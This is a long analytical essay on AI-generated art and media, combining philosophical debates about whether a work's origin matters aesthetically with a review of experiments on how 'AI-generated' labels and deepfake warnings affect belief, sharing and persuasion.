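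Goodman's argument gives people who care only about appearances a reason to want labels. If a picture library mixes AI images with photographs of hand-painted work and doesn't say which is which, its users may never learn how the two differ, or may form a false idea of what painters in a certain style did. Reliable labels would let users compare them. But this benefit shrinks as generators improve, and it disappears if no visible differences remain.

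Goodman's theory is vulnerable to the case where nobody could ever tell the two pictures apart, however long they practised. Goodman replied that looking alone can never prove this, so anyone who ties aesthetic difference to what people can see needs other evidence to rule out such a difference. *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* finds this reply inadequate, because an opponent can say that a difference counts if and only if someone could learn to detect it.

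The paper offers a repair based on the idea that people can experience the same picture in different ways, depending on what they know and what they compare it with. Someone who sees a painting as ground-breaking compared with earlier art has a different experience from someone who sees it as one more picture of its kind. A viewer could have either experience in front of the original or the copy, but seeing the picture as ground-breaking is accurate only in front of the original. On this account, two pictures can differ aesthetically even if nobody could ever tell them apart. The paper leaves open whether people really can see a picture as original, rather than just know that it is, and puts the burden of proof on those who doubt it.

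### Seeing a picture as the right kind of thing

Kendall Walton described how knowledge can affect appearance in "Categories of Art" (1970). He imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stand out from the wall in jagged or gently rolling relief, like models of hilly terrain. People in this society would see Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. Walton thought they would find it cold or lifeless, although it seems violent and dynamic to viewers who see it as a painting.

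Walton attributes this to which features people take for granted. Flatness is standard for paintings, so viewers ignore it and respond to the figures. In the imaginary society, the figures are standard and flatness is a striking choice. The same object therefore seems to have different aesthetic properties depending on the category in which people perceive it.

Walton thought some ways of seeing a work are better than others. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, lists Walton's four tests for the correct category. Four things count in a category's favour: the work has many of the category's standard features, the work seems better when people perceive it in that category, the artist meant people to perceive it that way, and the artist's society recognised the category. The last two tests depend on history. Walton argued that without them, a critic could turn a hack painting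 into a masterpiece by inventing a category in which its clichés are daring.

Fifty years later, Walton restated the theory in *Aesthetic Properties*. He still holds that people perceive aesthetic properties by looking and listening, but he thinks facts they can't see help determine which properties a work has. He says viewers often perceive a work correctly without research. On his account, a gallery visitor needs a note about origin only when the picture would otherwise lead them to put it in the wrong category.

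Nick Zangwill thinks Walton's conclusion is too sweeping. In his view, some properties, such as elegance and balance, belong to an object's lines and colours whatever its history. When people call the flat guernica lifeless, they may only mean that it is less lively than other guernicas, just as a small elephant is still a large animal. Savčić replies that this would require a single scale of liveliness on which every painting ranks below guernicas as a class, which seems implausible.

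Daniel Nathan raised a different objection, that critics can usually work out the right category from the work itself. A sensitive listener could have noticed that Arnold Schoenberg's early twelve-tone pieces fit no traditional category and proposed a new one, without knowing what Schoenberg intended. Walton answered that any piece fits countless absurd categories, such as music whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds, and that a critic can't tell from the work alone which ones to ignore. Walton seems right about strange works. For an ordinary landscape, Nathan's method is enough, whether a person or a machine made the picture.

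### Art as something a person did

Arthur Danto also started from things that look alike. In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited *Brillo Boxes*, which looked much like supermarket cartons of scouring pads, and people accepted them as art. Danto later imagined a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it, another is a landscape called *Red Square*, and another is just an object painted red. If these are different works, or aren't all works, the explanation must be something viewers can't see. Danto found it in the surrounding history and theory of art, which he called the artworld.

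Course notes from Utrecht University question what this theory adds to the observation that people in the art business treat certain objects as art. Danto's examples also concern what a work is more than how good it is. Someone can agree that Warhol's box is art and the supermarket's is not without thinking Warhol's looks any better.

Dutton's theory connects origin to value more directly. He imagines Smith, who is enchanted by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. On Koestler's view, Smith is a snob for losing his enthusiasm, because the sound hasn't changed. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he had been admiring what he took to be the pianist's own speed.

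Dutton argues that every work of art results from a performance, meaning that somebody solved problems within certain limits. A person who finds a handsome piece of driftwood can enjoy its shape, but can't sensibly call it witty or economical. Schubert's song "Erlkönig" is also pleasing, but listeners admire how he handled the three voices in Goethe's poem. Nobody can judge whether a performance succeeded without some idea of what the performer was trying to do and what stood in the way. Dutton thinks forgery is wrong because it misrepresents the achievement.

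Under his theory, not every fact about origin matters. Some stanzas by Keats would need no serious reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them, because the achievement would be much the same. But a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece prepared in advance misleads the audience, even though the musician prepared it alone. By this standard, using AI matters when it changes what the person did. Generating a drawing with AI would count, but using AI to remove dust from a scanned drawing hardly would.

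One could object that Dutton explains why people admire artists, not why their works are good. Smith may think less of the pianist and still love the sound. Dutton answers that admiration for achievement is part of the concept of art, so anyone who ignores a work's origins is no longer responding to it as art. That seems too strong, because many people dance to music without thinking about who made it, and it would be odd to say that they are not responding to it as music. Dutton's argument is more convincing if it claims only that achievement is one thing people reasonably value in art, and that they can be wrong about what an artist achieved.

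### Cameras and image generators

In the 1930s, the German critic Walter Benjamin wrote that an original artwork has an "aura", which comes from its presence in one place and everything that has happened to it there, and that mass reproduction wears this away. He thought it made little sense to ask which print of a photograph is the authentic one, because a photographer can make any number from the same negative. He didn't simply regret the change, because in his view reproduction also freed art from its old dependence on ritual.

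Museums still draw crowds to widely reproduced paintings, which suggests that copies may even increase an original's appeal. In a 2023 set of short essays by Avdeeff, Benn and colleagues, the philosopher Claire Benn predicts a similar effect for books. When AI novels are cheap and plentiful, she thinks, readers will value knowing that a particular person chose each word, and that sense of closeness will restore the aura. She compares such books to handmade mugs, which people want even when a factory version is sturdier, partly because owning one signals status. She expects publishers to charge a "human premium".

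Photography is also the precedent people cite most often when someone denies that AI images are art. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) quotes an anonymous critic who objected in 1865 that art must have something beyond "mere mechanism at the bottom of it". In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography art's most mortal enemy. The paper advises against similar attempts to dismiss AI images, because critics have often rejected new art forms that later won acceptance. Trujillo, a philosopher who defended AI art in 2022, points out that a photographer composes many pictures and exhibits only the best, much as the user of an image generator does.

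The precedent of photography supports accepting AI images as art, but it offers less support for concealing their origin. Photography became an art with its own standards, and people can admire photographers for skills like timing and framing because they usually know they are looking at a photograph. If someone sold a photograph as a very precise painting, Dutton would call it a misrepresented achievement, even though photography is an art. Photographs have mostly not needed a legal label because they look like photographs. AI images have no distinctive look, so viewers can't know from appearance which standards to apply.

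Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he produced mostly with the image generator Midjourney. Trujillo praises its expressive brush strokes as proof of the care that went into each element, and then explains that Allen painted nothing. Allen may well have taken great care over his prompts and his choice of image, but the apparent brushwork is no evidence of it. Walton holds that whether a work looks laboriously or hastily made matters aesthetically, and an image generator can make a picture look laboriously made when it was not.

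### Which theories philosophers apply to AI art

Trujillo relies mostly on theories that define art by its social and historical setting. Danto's artworld accepts AI pictures, since galleries show them, critics write about them and Christie's has auctioned them. Trujillo also cites Jerrold Levinson and Noël Carroll, who hold that people make art when they intend their work to relate to earlier art in a certain way. A user who chooses prompts and picks one result can have that intention. Trujillo adds that dismissing AI pictures because they assemble existing material would also mean dismissing collage and Marcel Duchamp's urinal.

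AI pictures can be art, but their origin may still affect their artistic value. Duchamp's urinal depends heavily on its origin, because it interests people as an ordinary object that an artist submitted to an exhibition. An identical urinal in a plumber's shop doesn't interest them.

Savčić comes closer to the question of value by applying Walton's tests to AICAN, a system from Rutgers University. Its developers trained it on more than 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art, rewarding output that resembled art and penalizing output that fitted an established style too closely. In one of their studies, most people couldn't reliably tell its pictures from human work. The developers took this, along with the pictures' novelty and appeal, as grounds for treating them as art.

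Savčić thinks these qualities aren't enough. AICAN's pictures may have features that are standard for several categories, and they may look better in one than in another. But no artist intended people to see them in a particular way, and they don't belong to a style that any society recognises. So when one viewer calls an AICAN picture vivid and another calls it sparse, neither is mistaken, just as nobody is mistaken about the mood of a cloud. Savčić concludes that the pictures are aesthetic objects, like clouds and mountains, not artworks.

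The argument depends on features of AICAN that the generators most people now use don't share. Savčić excludes pictures that human artists have modified. Somebody who asks Midjourney for an art nouveau poster has chosen an established style and intends people to see the result in it, which seems to satisfy both tests that AICAN failed. A critic can then correctly call the poster clumsy for art nouveau. By Walton's standards, the amount of human direction matters more than whether the tool was AI, which is roughly how Noti-Victor's distinction between authorship and assistance works.

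Lindsay Brainard, another contributor to the essays by Avdeeff and colleagues, is less interested in skill or category than in what a work reveals about its maker. She describes an imaginary student called Sage, who gives up drawing because AI can make pictures that are just as attractive. If good pictures were all that mattered, Brainard says, the story wouldn't be sad. She thinks Sage has overlooked "self-disclosure", the way creative work shows other people what its maker notices and cares about. Image generators can't do this because they have no self to disclose. Like Dutton, Brainard treats a work as something a person did, but she cares less about how difficult it was.

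Brainard's argument applies only partly when a person directs the generator, because their choice of subject or style can also reveal something about them. It doesn't apply much to commercial illustration that follows a client's instructions closely, even when a person draws every line. So the argument gives a reason to care who made a work, but whether AI was used is only a rough guide to how much the work reveals about its maker.

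*AI Art is Theft* gives a reason to care about a work's origin that doesn't depend on a theory of artistic value. It argues that popular image generators steal artists' creative labour, because their developers trained them on billions of images without consent. If that is right, even a magnificent picture from one of these generators has something wrong with it, as a well-cut stolen diamond does. The argument wouldn't apply to a generator trained only on pictures in the public domain or used with permission, so a buyer couldn't learn from an "AI-generated" label whether the objection applied.

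### Why novels and recordings are harder

Paintings suit the forgery debate because each is a single object with its own history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that Goodman called arts like painting "autographic", meaning that even the most exact duplicate of a work is not genuine. An etching can have many genuine prints, but etching is still autographic because each print must come from the artist's plate.

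Novels and musical compositions are "allographic". Any copy of *Emma* with the right words in the right order is genuine, whoever printed it, so literature has no equivalent of a forged copy of a Rembrandt. People can only lie about who wrote the text, as when a publisher presents a new novel as a lost work by Austen. Undisclosed AI novels belong in this group. Their closest parallel in painting is van Meegeren's *Emmaus*, which was also a new work under a false name.

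Jorge Luis Borges wrote a story about Pierre Menard, a fictional French author who sets out to write, centuries later, a text identical to part of *Don Quixote*. Goodman held that Menard had produced another copy of Cervantes's work. By the same reasoning, if a language model and a novelist independently wrote the same text, they would have produced the same novel. Levinson proposed that a musical work is a structure of sounds as a composer put it forward at a particular time. If literary works are also tied to their author and time, the model and the novelist have produced different works. Philosophers who disagree about Menard will therefore also disagree about whether the AI text and the novelist's text are the same work, even before they consider its value.

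Readers also can't see or hear most of what they admire in a novel. Walton accepts that his theory needs adapting for literature, and suggests that readers have something like perception when a story strikes them as witty or awkward. They read a text as a certain kind of work, such as fantasy or satire. Savčić borrows an example from Stacie Friend, the scene in *Gulliver's Travels* where courtiers win office by jumping on a rope. Someone who reads the book as fantasy sees a strange foreign custom, but someone who knows that Swift was writing satire sees an attack on politicians.

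Some literary genres seem to require a human life behind the text. A reader who takes a book for a memoir assumes that someone lived through the events, so learning that a model invented them would change almost everything about the experience. A reader of a detective story mostly wants a good puzzle. Songs vary in the same way. Benn thinks that many of Taylor Swift's fans would leave if they learned that someone else had written her lyrics, "despite not a note changing". A hidden human writer would disappoint them just as much as a machine would, as with a ghostwritten memoir.

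Recorded music is harder still because one track can have several origins. A composer may write the piece, a singer perform it and an engineer alter the performance. Dutton himself didn't object to recording Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* over several days, though he thought listeners ought to know that no singer could sustain such power through the whole opera on stage. In 2023 an anonymous artist known as Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve". Ghostwriter produced the beats and recorded an original vocal, then used AI to replace the voice with imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate for the voices but wrong for much of the rest of the track.

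In the same set of essays, Melissa Avdeeff, who studies popular music, reports that some listeners said they preferred the track to Drake's own songs. She asks why the use of AI should matter to people who enjoy the result, and notes that critics also called drum machines, synthesisers and autotune inauthentic before they became ordinary. Dutton could accept this, because he expected technology to keep changing what counts as an achievement. If recording companies routinely sped up pianists' recordings, he wrote, listeners would start praising the engineers.

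### From artistic value to a legal duty

Even if Dutton is right that Smith ought to know engineers accelerated the Liszt recording, it doesn't follow that the law should make the record company tell him. Many facts about origin affect how well people understand a work. Dutton mentions fifteenth-century Italian painters who had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, and whose pleasing colours were partly a solution to that constraint. Visitors understand the paintings less well if a museum leaves this off the wall label, but few people would think the museum should be fined.

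To justify a legal duty to disclose, legislators would also have to show that audiences are commonly mistaken about the use of AI, that they lose something significant as a result, and that a notice would correct the mistake without doing more harm than good. They would have to explain why a rule against lying isn't enough, since Dutton's complaint is about misrepresentation. Such a rule would stop a publisher from inventing a human author for an AI novel. It would also help writers who want to charge Benn's human premium, because buyers would have little reason to trust their claims if anyone could make them falsely.

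In the remaining cases, the seller says nothing. Dutton observes that piano critics assume the pianist's fingers produced the notes. When listeners rely on such an assumption, silence can mislead them, but audiences will assume less as AI becomes common. A general rule against misleading buyers can adapt to this change, though buyers and sellers may need lawsuits to find out what it requires. A statute that lists AI-made novels or songs would be clearer, but it could soon be based on an assumption that nobody makes any more.

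If Lessing and Beardsley are right that origin makes no aesthetic difference, buyers could still have the reasons Kysar gives for caring how something was made, and they may also want something that will keep its price. Even Koestler's snob is entitled to a real Vermeer after paying for one, and a dealer who knowingly supplies a van Meegeren can't defend against a fraud charge by proving that it is just as beautiful.

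The philosophical dispute therefore matters to policy mainly when a government has to defend a compulsory notice against the charge that it only satisfies curiosity, as Vermont did with its milk labels. If Dutton, Walton or Brainard is right, an audience that is wrong about a work's origin may misjudge the work itself, and the state can cite that as a harm. If Lessing is right, the state has to rely on other interests, such as protecting artists' livelihoods or preventing fraud.

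Dutton's theory also affects what a notice should contain. He wants people to know who achieved what, which a binary AI label can't convey. He imagined record companies crediting engineers alongside the performer, and similar credits would suit "Heart on My Sleeve" much better. They could name Ghostwriter as the producer and original vocalist and identify the imitated voices as AI-generated. Such credits would take more work than a single icon, and most listeners would never read them, but they would serve people like Smith, whose enjoyment depends on what the pianist did.

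## What labels do to belief and persuasion

Detailed credits would help people who want to appreciate a recording properly, but lawmakers and platforms usually want AI labels to keep people from believing fakes. Researchers test whether labels do this by showing some people a post, article or video with a label, showing others the same item without one, and comparing their answers.

A label meant to protect people from deception should lower belief in false content without changing belief in accurate content. A label meant only to report origin should change what people think about how the content was made and, ideally, nothing else.

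### Process, harm and hybrid labels on misleading images

Wittenberg and colleagues compared process labels with harm labels in two experiments in late 2023. They used AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading, with captions adapted from the original posts. Each participant saw one post and said how likely they were to share, like or comment on it, or to look for more information. After an unrelated task to distract them from the label, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

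The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 American participants. Some saw no label, and the rest saw "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". The second, in December 2023, had 4,356 new participants. Its labels used a process cue, a harm cue or, in hybrid labels, both. The process cue said either that AI had generated the image or, more vaguely, that someone had edited or digitally altered it. The harm cue said that the image could mislead people.

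Every label lowered belief, though some lowered it more than others. The average drop was 0.21 standard deviations (SD) in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. An SD measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small.

| Label | Experiment | Fall in belief compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October 2023 | 0.14 SD |
| "False" | October 2023 | 0.23 SD |
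| "Manipulated" | October 2023 | 0.27 SD |
| Altered and misleading (hybrid) | December 2023 | 0.28 SD |
| AI-generated and misleading (hybrid) | December 2023 | 0.34 SD |

A fall of 0.14 SD would move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.34 SD to about its 37th.

The hybrid labels, which combined the AI cue and the harm cue, lowered belief most. The December figures imply that each cue alone lowered belief by slightly more than 0.2 SD. Together they lowered it by 0.34 SD, less than the roughly 0.44 SD expected if their effects had added up. That shortfall was within the margin of error, although a similar one in ratings of the image's own credibility was not. One likely reason is that many people who learn that AI made a picture of a news event already suspect that the event didn't happen, so a warning that the picture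 could mislead them adds less.

The labels had weaker effects on what people said they would do. "AI-Generated" lowered the intention to share by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced intended sharing. The weak effect of "AI-Generated" might suit a platform that wants to inform viewers without discouraging them from sharing harmless AI pictures. But the label does little to stop a fake from spreading, and Wittenberg and colleagues recommend harm or hybrid labels for that purpose.

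These figures may overstate what labels achieve on a real platform. Even though participants looked at a single post, some said they missed the small banner under the image. They also reported what they would share, not what they did share. The bigger limitation is that every image was misleading, so a label that made people doubt everything would have looked just as effective.

### The same label on accurate content

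Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on both true and false content. In their first study (31 August to 4 September 2023), 1,976 Americans each saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false. Half of the 16 were original headlines, and the other half were versions that ChatGPT had written from the same articles. Depending on their group, participants saw no labels, AI labels on all or some of the ChatGPT headlines, AI labels on some human-written headlines as well, or "False" labels on the false headlines.

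The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated also lost credibility. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. A label that lowers both ratings equally leaves that gap unchanged, so it makes readers more doubtful without helping them tell true from false.

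Altay and Gilardi's second study, in March 2024, replicated the main result with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, although the effect was smaller. Neither study found that seeing AI labels lowered people's general trust in the news.

Labels on pictures have a similar effect. For *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU in April 2025. Each person judged 24 simulated social media posts, which paired true and false claims equally often with AI and human-made images. Labelling the AI images lowered belief in the false claims that appeared with them, as intended, but also in the true ones. It also made false claims more credible when they appeared with unlabelled, human-made images.

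The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that illustrated a true claim with an AI image, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. The accurate posts were therefore somewhat artificial. Participants also knew their task was to spot false claims, which probably made them more careful than people scrolling through a feed. Before the survey, the researchers held focus groups with 18 people, who expected labels to help them recognise AI images and avoid deception, but the survey results supported only part of this expectation.

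*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on political news with a total of 11,044 people. Labels made people less likely to mistake AI images for authentic ones, but also less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

Most of these studies recruited volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* avoided this problem by using a probability sample, drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report, beside a small "AI" icon. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point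 scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy.

Lower credibility can be harmful when the information is useful. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. When told at the outset that AI had generated a message, they found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. The messages were of professional quality, and people who got no notice didn't suspect AI. An agency that labels an AI-generated vaccination leaflet may therefore teach its readers less, but one that leaves the label off risks its reputation if they find out later.

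If disclosure is meant to prevent deception, these results count against a general AI label. In the invented feed of 1,000 items, 180 of the 200 AI-made items mislead nobody. If the label lowers belief in all 200 equally, nine honest items lose credibility for every misleading one. The label would be worthwhile only if believing a false item did at least nine times as much harm as doubting a true one. That may hold for a fake evacuation order, but hardly for most posts. In a feed where most AI images were misleading, as might happen during a riot, the same label would do much more good than harm.

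If the goal of disclosure is to tell people how content was made, lower belief in accurate content is a side effect rather than a failure. People who think the public has a right to this information can accept that some readers will trust the content less because of it. But they can't then call the label neutral, and it puts honest publishers who have to use it at a disadvantage.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

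People do not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". In Altay and Gilardi's first study, the "False" label lowered ratings of accuracy and sharing by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label. The "False" label is therefore more effective for a headline that is both false and AI-written.

Readers seem to assume that AI did nearly all the work. In the second study, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants one of three definitions before they read the headlines. One group learned that a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and that AI had only improved its clarity and style. Another learned that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The third learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

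With either of the first two definitions, the label had no significant effect on how people rated the headlines. When participants believed AI had done everything, the label lowered ratings by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point drop when they got no definition. So people who saw the label without a definition reacted much like people who had been told that no human was involved.

The EU does not require labels on AI-written news that an editor has checked, so a label on a European news article should mean roughly what readers already assume. China requires labels even on AI content that a person has checked carefully, so the same assumption would often be wrong there. A short explanation could correct that assumption if people read it. Participants in the experiment had to read theirs, because the researchers asked them what the definition meant before showing them any headlines.

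Familiarity with AI may matter as well. In the British experiment, half of the participants first read a brief description of generative AI and its use in journalism. The researchers expected the description to strengthen the label's negative effect, but it weakened it. The published figures imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the description, and by about 0.08 points among those who had. In mid-2024, 53% of the British adults the researchers asked had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure.

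The researchers suggest that the description made AI seem more ordinary, so the label came as less of a shock. If they are right, the effect may have shrunk since 2024 as more people began to use AI. But familiarity could strengthen the effect for some readers, such as those who have seen many fakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues still found lower belief in accurate claims in April 2025. All the experiments described so far are more than a year old, so their general pattern is a better guide to readers in late 2026 than their exact figures.

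### When labels change perceived origin but not belief

Another paper, *It Works When It Works*, found in two online experiments with political images that AI labels did not affect whether people thought the images were truthful or said they would engage with them. The labels did make people think humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not it was really AI-made, so participants evidently believed the labels.

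The finding on engagement fits the weak effect of the "AI-Generated" label on sharing in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The finding on belief seems to contradict theirs and those of most of the studies above. These results on belief can be partly reconciled, because a label affects belief only if viewers first accept that AI made the picture and then decide that this is a reason to doubt what it shows.

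The second step depends on whether the picture serves as evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues used images whose captions made a specific claim, and the image was often the main evidence for it. If someone's only reason to believe an event happened is a picture of it, learning that AI made the picture removes that reason. Many political images instead express an opinion that viewers already share or reject, such as that a candidate is heroic or sinister. Learning that AI made such an image gives them little reason to reconsider.

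This can't be the whole explanation, because *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also dealt with politics and found lower belief. However, its participants judged whole news posts, which make factual claims in words. Results can also depend on whether researchers ask about the image or the claim, because the same person can accept a claim as true and still call the picture beside it untruthful, or the reverse.

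The effects are also small enough for experiments to miss. If each person gives one rating, an experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.14 SD. A smaller experiment could therefore find no significant effect even if the real effect were the size Wittenberg and colleagues measured. The safest reading of the disagreement is that the label "AI-generated" reliably changes beliefs about origin but has a small and variable effect on beliefs about truth.

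This is close to what supporters of an origin trigger should want, since the label shows how the picture was made and mostly leaves people to draw their own conclusions. It is discouraging for anyone who wants labels to stop deception, because a voter could know that a picture was AI-made and think it no less truthful.

### A study in which labels helped false posts

One experiment found that AI labels made false posts more credible. Lin and Zhang published it in the *Journal of Science Communication* in March 2026, with data from March to May 2024. They had GPT-4 write posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, based on articles from an official Chinese website that debunks scientific rumours. Four posts gave correct information about subjects such as food safety and heart health, and four repeated the rumours as if they were true. Each of 433 people rated all eight posts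 for credibility on a five-point scale, some of which carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

The label made correct posts about 0.2 points less credible, much as in the Western studies. It made false posts more credible, apparently by about 0.7 points, based on the published coefficients. Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite for both kinds of post. They suggest that the label leads readers to assume machines are objective, which helps claims that sound factual, and that it also makes the explanations in correct posts seem cold. They add that people in China view AI more favourably than people in Western countries do.

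The choice of posts suggests another explanation. Lin and Zhang pretested draft posts and kept only false ones that people already found hard to believe, with average scores between 1.5 and 2.5, and correct ones that scored above 3.5. The label then moved both kinds towards the middle of the scale. The same pattern would appear if the label simply made people less sure of their first impression. If so, a label wouldn't make a false post more credible to readers who had initially found it convincing, and might make it less so.

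The result is also hard to generalise, because it rests on only four false texts and its effect of 0.7 points is far larger than others in this field. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, and Wittenberg and colleagues, found that labels lowered belief in false posts. Lin and Zhang's finding is therefore weak evidence that labels generally make misinformation more believable, and better evidence that a label's effect depends on the audience and its prior beliefs. For regulators who want AI labels to serve as warnings, this means that an effect measured on Americans may not carry over to other countries.

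Lin and Zhang propose testing a second notice beside the AI label to say that nobody has independently verified the information. This would be a hybrid label like those in Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment, but it would warn about a lack of checking rather than harm.

### Persuasion that survives the label

A label might make an argument seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each message argued for one of four policies that most people hadn't thought much about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

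Support rose by an average of 9.74 points, regardless of who was said to have written the message. Among people told that an expert AI model had written it, 94.6% believed that it had. The difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. The experiment can't exclude a small effect, but even at the edge of that margin, a label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasion. Older people were a partial exception, because messages labeled as AI-written persuaded them about 3 points less than messages labeled as human-written.

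The design may have favoured the AI author slightly, because participants read that the model was an expert, which a platform's label wouldn't say. But the British experiment had a similar result with a plainer label. Readers who saw the label trusted the article a little less, but support for universal basic income was practically identical with and without it.

Whether this is a problem depends on the message. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the GPT-4o texts and asked the model to argue from evidence. A reader convinced by that evidence has no obvious reason to discard it on learning that an AI assembled it. If the aim is to prevent deception, labels did no harm by leaving these messages just as persuasive, but they would fail if they left misleading messages just as persuasive.

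Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave participants a misleading AI-generated article in two experiments with 1,223 people in total. The article affected their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand, meant to reduce trust in AI-generated information, lowered that trust in general but didn't significantly reduce this article's influence. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading, like those on many real services, had no effect either.

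Debunking, which means explaining afterwards what the article had got wrong, did work. This supports targeting deception more directly than any comparison of label wording does, because debunking dealt with the content and the remedies that failed dealt with its source. Debunking is also far more expensive. A company can attach a disclaimer to a billion answers at almost no cost, but somebody has to write or at least check each correction, which then has to reach the people who read the original.

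The result also weakens Fisher's argument that labels can put readers on guard against persuasive AI-written prose. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, readers became more wary of AI text in general, but the misleading article still influenced them.

### Videos that people know are fake

One would expect a label to help most with video, since a viewer who knows a confession is fabricated has no reason to believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments between November 2022 and September 2024, with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

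In the first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like a secretly filmed conversation in a bar, in which a fictional local official admitted to taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor and, for the deepfake, replaced his face with another man's. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the third experiment, British participants watched a video, made entirely by generative AI, in which a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating a burger.

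Warnings considerably reduced the videos' influence. In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who saw it with a warning. In the control version, 10.4% thought him guilty, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence. In the third experiment, 87.5% of people believed the influencer's confession because of the video without a warning, compared with 56% with one.

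Across the three experiments, 129 people read a warning and agreed that the confession video was fake. Of these, 64 still relied on what it showed to conclude that the person was guilty.

One explanation is that people find it hard to set aside a vivid scene even after learning that it is false, as earlier research on corrected misinformation has found. Another is that Carter and the influencer were invented characters, so participants might have treated the fake as part of the story, much as cinema audiences accept that a villain is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Whether Carter is guilty has no true answer outside the experiment, whereas a voter who hears that a video of a real politician is fake can look for other evidence.

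Work on politicians suggests that the problem extends to real people. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe that the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week. So a correction can reduce belief in a deepfake and still leave a politician's reputation damaged for at least some days, which could include polling day.

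*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* examined a fake video in which an alleged witness accuses someone else of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness didn't make a warning about the video more effective.

Warnings can also harm people's judgement of real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants saw a general notice that deepfakes exist, with no claim about the video they were about to watch. The notice didn't make them more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less sure that Carter was guilty, even when the video was genuine, and their average rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general notices. Under a broad disclosure scheme, frequent reminders about AI could make people doubt genuine recordings too.

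If disclosure targets deception, these results support warnings specific to one video, together with removal where the harm is serious. A warning that halves a fake's influence is worth having, but someone discredited by a fabricated confession would still be harmed by the influence that remains. If disclosure targets origin, the results show that people who know how a video was made may still reason badly from it. They may still be entitled to that knowledge, but having it doesn't ensure that they can protect themselves.

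### Showing evidence instead of a label

A different approach is to show readers the evidence for a claim. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a side panel that shows how many of a text's claims have been verified and lists the sources. They call the measure "provenance density", although it is about evidence for the claims, not the history of the file.

In the experiment, 81 people each read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were genuine, and others were fluent but made up, mentioning, for instance, a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the evidence panel, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10.

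| What readers saw | Average rating of fabricated texts | Average rating of genuine texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

People couldn't tell fabricated texts from genuine ones without a signal, but with the panel they mostly could. The panel raised belief in accurate texts and lowered belief in fabricated ones, which is what someone worried about deception would want. No AI label in the larger studies did both.

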